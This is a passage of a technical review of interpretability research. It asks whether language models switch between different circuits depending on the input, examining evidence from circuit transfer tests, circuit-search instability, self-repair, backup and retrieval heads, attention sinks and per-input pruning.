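The evidence doesn't fully support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase a task in endless ways. The templates differ in more than phrasing, because only some require the model to move information between positions. In "The authors that the guard", the next verb agrees with the last word, so the information the model needs is already at the position where it makes its prediction. In "The author from the towns", attention has to bring that information from an earlier noun. If the two groups divide along this line, the model has one route for each problem rather than a new circuit for every phrasing. Transfer tests between the groups would show whether either route can handle both problems.

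In one example in the paper, Wu and colleagues took from one prompt a circuit that should promote plural verbs. When they patched it in another prompt, the model came to favour singular verbs instead.

They also tested whether training a model with very few non-zero weights would make it use one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates did increase in the sparser models, but overlap between unrelated tasks increased by a similar amount. Both increases may have occurred because the sparser models had fewer parts available for any circuit.

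### How often a component recurs

With a circuit for every prompt, researchers can also count how many prompts use each component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks, in five models. Let $C_i$ be the highest-scoring 10% of components on prompt $i$. The task's circuit at a consensus threshold $P$ is the set $S_P$ of components that appear in at least a share $P$ of the $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that lies in this set:

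$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

The median reuse of 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks, mentioned earlier, counts a component as reused if it appears in at least 50% of the circuits, which is a lenient threshold. If half the prompts used one mechanism and the other half used another with no shared components, every component would appear in exactly half of the circuits. Reuse would then be 100% at a threshold of 50% and zero at 51%. In the actual models, mean reuse fell to 60.8% at a threshold of 85% and to 38.5% at 100%, where a component has to appear on every prompt. Some of the fall must come from errors in the scores, but the high figure at 50% can't rule out selection.

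High reuse also doesn't mean that the shared components are specific to the task. The paper compares the accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under a second scoring method. Many of the shared components are whole MLP blocks, which probably do general work for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. Two prompts could also use the same block but entirely different neurons in it.

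For single neurons, reuse fell from about 4% at the 50% threshold to almost zero at 85%. The few that recurred were much more specific to their task, with a difference of 29.4 points under EAP-IG. The indirect-object task was an exception, since ablating its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

Low reuse of neurons alone is weak evidence of selection. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons, so many could have nearly equal scores, and small changes would then determine which ones are in the top 10%. We would again need to test transfer, by checking whether the neurons chosen on one prompt can perform the task on another.

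### Several mechanisms, but not necessarily more computation

A task can involve several mechanisms without the input selecting between them. Rai and colleagues cite work by Chughtai and colleagues on factual recall, in which several independent mechanisms each contribute to the same answer. If all of them contribute on every prompt, the circuit is static. The same question arises for arithmetic, because Nikankin and colleagues found that models solve it with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm. If different sums need different heuristics, the input does select between them.

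In entity binding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms where earlier work had identified a single circuit. This could help explain why transfer in Qwen worsens as the two objects get further apart in the list. The balance between the mechanisms may shift gradually with position, with no point where one circuit replaces another.

The results on variants and templates are evidence of selection, strongest for the few pairs that clearly fail to transfer in both directions. They don't show input-dependent resource use. If a model had two fixed circuits of 50 edges each, one for names and one for letters, the circuits would fail the transfer tests and form two clusters, but the model would use 50 edges on every prompt. Most of the experiments could hardly detect a change in circuit size, because they fix the size in advance. Rai and colleagues compare circuits at 5% of edges,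 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes the same share of components on every prompt, and Wu and colleagues compare circuits with the same target number of edges. ACC++ lets the size of circuits vary, but it clusters them by the signals they share.

The one-way transfers don't show that harder prompts use more of the model. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects works on lists of two, with a score of 1.98, but the circuit for lists of two scores only 0.68 on lists of eight, where the eight-object circuit scores 1.06. Both circuits have the same number of edges, so the difference must come from which edges they contain. A test of resource use would hold faithfulness fixed, at 0.9 for example, and measure how many edges the model needs for each list length from two to eight objects.

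## When is a difference between circuits only an artefact of the method?

The same search, run on two samples of the same kind of prompt, can return circuits that share well under half of their edges. So before interpreting a difference between the circuits for two groups of inputs, we need to know how much the circuits would differ if the model handled both groups the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words in the prompts are.

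### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target word, a task suited to induction heads. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the bands are matched for word length. A fifth, control condition mixes the bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues generated three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, on each dataset with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

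Judging by overlap alone, the circuits depend slightly on word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band had a higher average Jaccard index than two from different bands. The gap was 0.013 to 0.032, and its confidence intervals excluded zero. In the largest model, the index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so almost all of the difference between a rare-word and a common-word circuit would also appear between two rare-word circuits. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would miss this, because they could measure only the overlap between bands.

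Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found in only one of five conditions are specific to that condition by adding them to a "universal core" of edges found in all five. Edges for handling rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% did. Most of these edges weren't typical of their band, since 87–93% appeared in only one of the three extractions.

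The universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions, performs poorly by itself because one extraction that misses an edge by chance is enough to exclude it. In the largest model, the core reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions did much better, recovering at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in the four larger models.

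The internal representations were also interchangeable between bands. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, the four larger models switched to that prompt's target at least 94% of the time, as they did when both prompts came from the same band. I give this less weight than the edge results because the exchange worked best in late layers (layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model), where the stream probably already holds the answer. It shows that the models end up with the answer in the same format across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how they compute it.

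Two results fit less neatly. First, whole circuits transferred better in one direction. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the search kept 3.2% of edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. If rare words need more edges, that would be input-dependent resource use, but the search used a fixed threshold rather than a fixed accuracy, so the difference in size alone doesn't show that they do.

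The band-specific edges also kept a small advantage on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The paper treats this as a product of resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation leaves the larger models near chance, so little advantage could appear there. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models is bigger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, though too variable to be statistically significant. A weak frequency effect remains possible.

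### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

All of these scores come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many circuit studies use source-level evaluation, a more generous test that keeps every edge leaving a component if the search selected at least one of them.

Suppose a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selects one. An edge-level test sends the head's clean output along that edge and its corrupted output along the other 49. A source-level test sends the clean output along all 50, so the circuit's score includes the effect of 49 edges it doesn't contain.

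Measuring accuracy at source level rather than edge level inflates it most for incomplete circuits. The universal core of the largest model is about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference is 22 points. Accuracy can rise less for the full circuits, which in the largest model already average 88% at edge level.

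Source-level evaluation can hide a real difference between circuits as easily as a false one. Suppose a model used the same heads for rare and common words but different connections between those heads. Each circuit would pass a source-level transfer test on the other's prompts, because the test would restore the missing connections.

### Would these tests notice a real difference?

A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests couldn't have found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt sets which rule applies. Depending on the cue, the model must either find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

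Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke the copying but not the table, while ablating the MLPs did the reverse. So the researchers knew before searching for circuits that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The pipeline found the difference in all six. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule but 57.7% on the other, close to what guessing between the two rules' answers would give. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

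This is an easy case, though, because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share most of their heads, and the control doesn't show that the tests would distinguish them.

The main result also held on a second task, subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit of band-specific edges transferred, and the edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model was the only one whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage, 1.9 points, on the band they came from. Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and the better direction of transfer reversed in four of the five models. This is evidence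 against the idea that rare words generally need more edges.

The study has other limits, which its authors state:

- **Power.** Depending on the model, the copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points.
- **Token positions.** Since ACDC ignores token positions, two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still pass the transfer test.
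- **Features.** The circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs. Rare and common words could activate different features inside them.

They did find one effect of frequency that doesn't depend on circuit extraction. When they applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, the models settled on their final prediction 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones.

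### Two heads that can do the same job

Why does the search return such different circuits for one mechanism? Part of the answer is redundancy. Let heads X and Y both copy the right answer, and let a later component cap their combined effect, so that either is nearly enough. On two datasets for the same task, the model favours the right answer by these amounts, in logits:

| Heads left intact | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
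|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| X only | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Y only | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A greedy search tests head X before head Y and removes a head if doing so lowers performance by less than 0.1 logits. On dataset 1, removing X would lower performance by 0.15, so the search keeps X. Removing Y then lowers it by only 0.05, so the search removes Y and the circuit is X. On dataset 2, removing X lowers performance by only 0.05, so the search removes X. It then has to keep Y, the only head left.

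Each circuit keeps 95% of the effect on the other dataset, so a transfer test correctly shows that the two are largely interchangeable. Comparing them by overlap would wrongly suggest complete specialisation, because they have no components in common. The search threshold also affects which circuits are found. With a limit of 0.2 logits, the search returns only Y on both datasets, and with a limit of 0.01 it returns both heads on both.

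Methods that score each component separately may also exclude both heads from the circuit, which then loses the whole behaviour. Both heads may rank low because removing either one from the intact model lowers performance by at most 0.15 logits.

The frequency study has some direct evidence that ACDC's choices were this marginal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges again with EAP-IG, between 59% and 84% of the band-specific edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while the edges of the universal core typically ranked well above it. But these results don't show whether the models contain several independent routes, as in the example, or whether ACDC selects inconsistently among edges that hardly matter. Deciding between these explanations would require ablating several of the alternative circuits in the same model, separately and together.

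### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

A ranking of edges can also change when there is no redundancy, because an edge's effect varies between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) patched every edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

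Patching gives the exact effect for a given pair of prompts, so the spread in the exact scores comes from the model and might reflect selection. The additional spread under edge attribution patching (EAP) comes from the approximation.

Either kind can change which edges the circuit includes. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and their scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05, and the weaker edge has the higher average in about a quarter of datasets. If the standard deviation is 1.5, this happens in about two fifths of datasets.

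Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets with replacement 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the Greater-Than task, and each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of prompts. The reported Jaccard index of 0.086 means the two circuits shared three edges.

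The results for that model's other two tasks are harder to interpret. Those circuits had between 3 and 25 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Since none of the settings found a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour well, it is not surprising that they produced different circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. That requirement is reasonable for a claim about particular edges, but too strict as a test of whether the mechanism is stable. In the four larger Pythia models, copying circuits from the same band had an average index of only 0.39 to 0.59, yet they worked equally well on each other's data.

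More data would reduce sampling noise, but it wouldn't help if several circuits fit equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Méloux and co-workers checked every possible circuit in small networks trained on Boolean functions. Many different circuits made no errors, and their number grew quickly with network size.

The faithfulness score can itself create differences between prompts, because it divides the shift in the circuit's output by the shift in the full model's. Suppose that moving from the corrupted to the clean prompt shifts the full model's output by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6. The circuit scores 0.75. On another prompt, the model's output shifts by only 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3. The error is still 0.2, but the score is 3. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single prompts often result from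 a small shift in the full model's output, not from a failure of the circuit.

### Self-repair

Another problem with ablation is that the rest of the model can respond to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate for missing parts.

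Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A necessity test would put the head's importance at 0.2.

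On a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model predicted better without the head. This variation can make a constant mechanism look input-dependent. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits on each of two prompts, and when we ablate it, the model makes up for 0.1 on the first and 0.45 on the second. The net drop is then 0.4 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. If we call a head necessary when ablating it lowers the logit by more than 0.2, this head is necessary only on the first prompt, although it contributed the same amount on both.

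Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything left in it counts for slightly more. If the factor was $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

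With a logit of 15, a direct contribution of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less after the ablation. These neurons differ between prompts.

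### Recruited heads and released heads

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are the clearest case of apparent recruitment. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.28 from its original value of 2.57.

A score computed for one component at a time in the intact model may not distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of ablating a head grows once the main heads are removed. For head Y on dataset 1 above, the effect grows from 0.05 logits with X present to 2.85 with X removed. Their own measure, which uses the model's whole output distribution, ranked one of the eight documented backups above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.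 When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much the model is damaged.

These experiments show what the backups do after a researcher has disabled the name movers. To show that the input ever causes the same change, we would still need to find ordinary prompts on which the name movers contribute little and the unaltered model depends on the backups.

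It is also unclear how much the backups change their behaviour, if at all. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the name movers to two negative heads, which normally suppress the name that the model is about to predict. With the name movers gone, these heads have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression makes up for part of the loss.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. An ordinary ablation compares two states, with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds in proportion to its input. They instead changed the signal gradually. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons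 to a "dose" $\lambda$, where 1 is their normal value, −1 is their value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ (a neuron or a direction in the weights) contributed to the correct verdict. Most followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is neutral. A researcher who measured only these two values in an ablation study might report that the unit had begun to compensate for the ablation, even though the same rule produces both values.

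Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

The evidence is still narrow. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units in the four larger models because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and they measured a single answer token. They also acknowledge that the half-dose results show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. Three of the ten indirect-object heads did not fit the law.

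A fixed rule is compatible with the dormant backups that Gong and colleagues describe. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 3$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 when the signal is neutral. It would look dormant and then recruited, without any change in how it responds to its input.

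## Do attention heads and neurons switch on and off with the input?

In an unmodified model, an attention head can contribute a lot to the output on one text and almost nothing on another, and in some models most MLP neurons are inactive on any given token. These patterns suggest input-dependent selection, but to show it, researchers need to find that the output depends on a head or neuron for some inputs and not for others. Many published measurements record only where a head attends or how strongly a neuron fires.

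### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied heads that copy information from a long text into the answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack task, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asks a question that only the needle answers. They counted a head as copying a token when its highest attention weight fell on a needle token that matched the one the model was producing. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies, averaged over about 600 tests per model. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1.

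Some of these heads depended on the context more than others. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases. But a fixed set of heads still mattered on new inputs. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest average scores, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 on needles they hadn't used to choose the heads. Masking random heads lowered scores much less.

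In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues argue that such averages hide changes from one token to the next. Their needle is a "magic word" made of random characters, which the model has to repeat. At each step $t$ they give head $h$ a score of 1 or 0:

$$S_t(h) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,i^* \in I_{\text{needle}} \ \text{and}\ x_{i^*} = \hat y_t\,\big],$$

where $i^*$ is the position with the head's highest attention weight, $I_{\text{needle}}$ is the set of needle positions, $x_{i^*}$ is the token at $i^*$ and $\hat y_t$ is the token the model produces. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. On average 12.97 were active per step, with a standard deviation of 7.69, and 238 were active at least once. The sets for consecutive steps had an average Jaccard index of only 0.28.

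The all-or-nothing score exaggerates some of these changes. A head that gives 0.41 of its attention to the right needle token and 0.40 to the first token of the text counts as active. If the two weights swap, it counts as inactive, although it still copies almost as much of the needle. Every head also scores 0 when the model produces a token that isn't in the needle, such as a full stop after the answer. The spread of 7.69 would be evidence of input-dependent resource use only if the number of active heads varied with some measured property of the input.

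### Overlap with a fixed list

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with fixed lists of the heads that score highest on average. The Jaccard index fell from 0.3512 for a list of 20 heads to 0.1236 for a list of 100. They concluded that even the longer lists leave out most of the active heads, and that the active heads aren't simply drawn from a slightly larger fixed pool.

The opposite seems true, based on their numbers. A list of 100 heads makes the denominator of the Jaccard index at least 100, so with 13 active heads the index can't exceed 0.13, even if every active head is on the list.

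The same reasoning gives a minimum for the overlap. If $A$ is the set of active heads and $L$ is a list of $k$ heads, then

$$|A \cap L| = J(A, L)\,|A \cup L| \ge k\,J(A, L).$$

For the list of 100, the average overlap is at least $100 \times 0.1236 = 12.36$ of the 12.97 active heads.

| Heads on the list | Reported index | Upper limit | Active heads on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3512 | 0.65 | at least 54% |
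| 50 | 0.2106 | 0.26 | at least 81% |
| 100 | 0.1236 | 0.13 | at least 95% |

If the published averages cover the same steps, a list of 100 heads covers at least 89% to 99.5% of the active heads in the other four models, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 heads were active at least once. At least 138 of them are not on the list of 100, but together those heads add at most 0.61 active heads per step on average.

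The pool of 100 heads is still a tenth of the model's total, and only about 13 are active at a time. The model could therefore rely on different heads from this fixed pool at different steps, but overlap can't show whether it does.

### Masking the active heads

To test whether the model needs the active heads, Lin and colleagues ran it once at each step, discarded the token, masked every head that had scored 1, and ran it again. Llama 3.1 8B then failed at almost every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads, taken from the top of the fixed list or chosen at random, hurt performance less.

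This result doesn't rule out a static mechanism. The researchers picked the active heads because they attended to the token the model was about to produce, so masking them should do more damage than masking heads that copy well on average. Suppose 20 heads share the copying, and chance determines which 13 attend most strongly to the right token at each step. Masking the active heads removes all 13, while masking a fixed 13 of the 20 removes only about eight of the active ones on average. The first mask does more harm, even though no input requires particular heads.

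The two masks also differed in size at individual steps. When 25 heads were active, the first mask removed all 25, while the fixed mask still removed about 13. An answer with a single wrong character counted as a failure, so one badly damaged step was enough to make the whole answer fail. A better control would mask the heads that were active at the same step of a different prompt, with both masks matched for size and for total attention to the needle. If the heads are specific to the input, the mask from the other prompt should do less damage.

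In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues masked up to 20 of the active heads. Accuracy fell from 1 to 0, even though several heads from the top-20 list became active in response. Lin and colleagues call the active heads irreplaceable, but accuracy would also collapse if the model used the same heads on every input and the mask removed most of them.

They also report that the model's final hidden state predicts which heads will be active, and suggest that the model has an internal planning mechanism. The correlation was 0.966 for the current step, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after that. The last layer's state already contains the outputs of the heads at the current step, so the first figure isn't a prediction. The other two may reflect little more than a model's tendency to keep copying a string once it has started.

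The masking result held on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The researchers scored each head by how much of its attention went to the relevant facts, excluding attention to the first and most recent tokens. This score doesn't depend on the next token, which removes part of the selection problem. But they chose the heads at each step for attending to the right evidence, so we'd still expect masking them to do more damage.

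In a fairer comparison, a small network predicted five useful heads from the current hidden state, and the model could then read only the passages those heads attended to. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted heads gave an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for a fixed set of five. In Llama 3.2 3B, the fixed set did better, by 0.539 to 0.499, and in the other three models the predicted heads were ahead by less than 0.02. With ten heads instead of five, the predicted heads' lead in Llama 3.1 8B shrank to 0.011. This is modest evidence that the most informative heads change with the context, but it doesn't show that the model itself relies on different heads.

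### Attention sinks and dormant heads

When the models in the first study invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text. That token was acting as an attention sink, as in the earlier account of node gating. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is useful, the head can put nearly all its weight on one whose value vector is close to zero, which keeps the head's output close to zero too.

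Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 5. If a head puts 98% of its attention on the first token, its output has length at most $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 5 = 0.198$. If the same head puts 98% on one of the other tokens, its output has length at least 4.8. The head's learned weights are the same in both cases, and the attention pattern turns it on or off.

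Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a clear example of a head that switches with the input in Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attends to various positions in computer code from GitHub, but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia, which is direct evidence of selection. They found many other heads that change with the context, but featured this one because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret.

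They could control the condition more precisely in a one-layer transformer trained on a toy task. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. Everywhere else, it had to predict the next character from fixed letter-pair statistics. The attention head attended to the first token except at triggers. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. Removing the MLP reduced those other predictions almost to chance level, while copying remained much better than chance.

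A single punctuation mark can switch an attention head on. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest. These measurements suggest that the head follows an if-else rule, but ablating it on text with and without apostrophes would provide stronger evidence.

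In some architectures, a head can go dormant without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a single softmax attention layer needs a sink to solve a similar trigger task almost perfectly. A layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve it without one, because its attention weights can all be zero. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, under certain geometric assumptions, a softmax head can switch off completely only by using a sink.

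A transformer can also give each head a gate that scales its output. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found that gates specific to each head and query cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A researcher who identified dormant heads by their heavy attention to the first token would find few in such a model, even if the gates were shutting many heads off.

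### When a sink does something

A sink can also contribute to the computation. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use it to broadcast. In a broadcasting head, the sink has a value vector of ordinary size, and the head adds roughly the same vector at every position that attends to the sink. Both kinds of head have the same attention pattern.

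Researchers tested the distinction on image-processing transformers by setting the sink's value to zero. This had little effect on the final layer for heads that seemed to do nothing, but a clear effect for heads that seemed to broadcast. We can't assume that the two kinds are equally common in language models, but the test would work there too.

When they gave the sink of a dormant head an ordinary value, or stopped the head from attending to the sink, the final layer changed a lot. The model didn't need the head's output, but it did depend on that output staying near zero. The queries and keys that keep a dormant head on its sink are therefore part of the used compute, even though the head writes almost nothing. Zero ablation misses this because it replaces a near-zero output with zero.

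Small outputs may also carry information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, argues that sink values act as a bias shared across tokens. Rotating head outputs towards the direction of this bias improved performance.

### Removing many heads at once

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored every attention head in 14 models on each input, set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could remove 12.2% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best score for each model, the figure ranged from 5.8% to 20.6%.

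Attention to the first token was a poor guide, identifying only 4.6% of heads as removable. In most models, the best score was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. This makes sense because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors. However, the comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because their 12.2% comes from choosing the best of eleven alternatives for each model on the same benchmark, while the 4.6% comes from a single score.

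Removing the heads gives much better evidence than measuring their outputs, because it directly tests whether the model works without them. Removing them together also rules out the possibility that each is dispensable only while the others remain. But average accuracy can hide losses on some questions if there are gains on others.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the set of inactive heads changes from one input to the next. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for every input but compared them with random heads, not with a fixed list of the same size. In one model, the percentage of inactive heads in each layer was similar across three benchmarks, but this would be true whether the inactive heads stayed the same or changed with the input. To find out, researchers would need to remove the same 12% of heads for every input and measure how much accuracy the model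 loses.

### Silent neurons

Neurons can be silent in a stricter sense. In an MLP that uses ReLU, many neurons have an activation of exactly zero, so skipping them can't change the output. *BitSparse* (2026) found that, on average, 92.73% of the activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model that combines attention with other kinds of layers and uses a squared ReLU.

The share hardly changed between batches of text. The lowest average among 256 batches was 91.76%, less than one percentage point below the overall mean. This gives no sign of input-dependent resource use, although averaging over a batch could hide differences between individual tokens. The share alone also doesn't show selection, because it doesn't indicate which neurons were silent.

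Most modern language models use smoother activation functions such as SiLU and GELU, which rarely produce exact zeros. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many of their activations are still small enough to treat as zero. These are weaker evidence than exact zeros that a neuron is switched off, because small contributions can add up. If 10,000 neurons each raise a logit by 0.0002, together they raise it by 2. A small activation can also have a large effect if the neuron's output weights are large.

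To find out how many neurons they can ignore, researchers therefore have to run the model without them. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) points out that suppressing a large share of the small activations can make the model's representations unstable, and adds "spontaneous neurons" to compensate.

If a neuron's activation is exactly zero at a position, removing its output there has no effect. The answer may still depend on the neuron staying inactive, as with the "can't answer" features that Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses when it recognises a name. Zero ablation can't reveal this dependence because it leaves the activation unchanged, but patching in a nonzero activation from another prompt can.

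### Per-input and fixed pruning

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of skipping both heads and neurons. They ran OPT models of 30 to 175 billion parameters twice on each input, first to record which heads and neurons had large outputs, and then using only those. The models performed about as well when they skipped up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons for a token. They call this contextual sparsity.

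These numbers are much higher than the 12% of heads in the later study, but the results aren't directly comparable. The models, tasks and allowed accuracy loss all differ, and OPT uses ReLU, which makes many of its neurons easy to skip. The models in *Deja Vu* are also old, so the 80% shouldn't be applied to current ones.

Being able to skip a high percentage of neurons on each input without loss doesn't imply that the layer selects different neurons for different inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each input needs 100 of them. If all inputs need the same 100, researchers can permanently delete the other 900, and the mechanism is static. If ten kinds of input each need a separate 100, researchers can still skip 90% of the neurons on any one input, but a fixed set has to include all 1,000. To distinguish these cases, researchers can compare a set chosen for each input with a fixed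 set of the same size, using new inputs.

Fixed pruning works up to a point. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite 2019 studies that permanently removed heads with only minor losses. For OPT, however, Liu and colleagues report a much better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency from choosing units for each input than from fixed pruning. They also checked that different examples use different units, so a head skipped on one example may be needed on another. The comparison with fixed pruning is better evidence of selection than the 80% or 95% figures.

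They then trained small networks to predict which heads and neurons would be needed. The networks use the input to a layer's attention block to predict which neurons that layer's MLP will need, and the input to the MLP to predict which heads the next layer will need. Predictions from individual tokens were inaccurate, but predictions from states that included the context were good enough to use. These are forecasts because they are made before the heads and neurons run, unlike the correlation between retrieval heads and the final hidden state at the same step.

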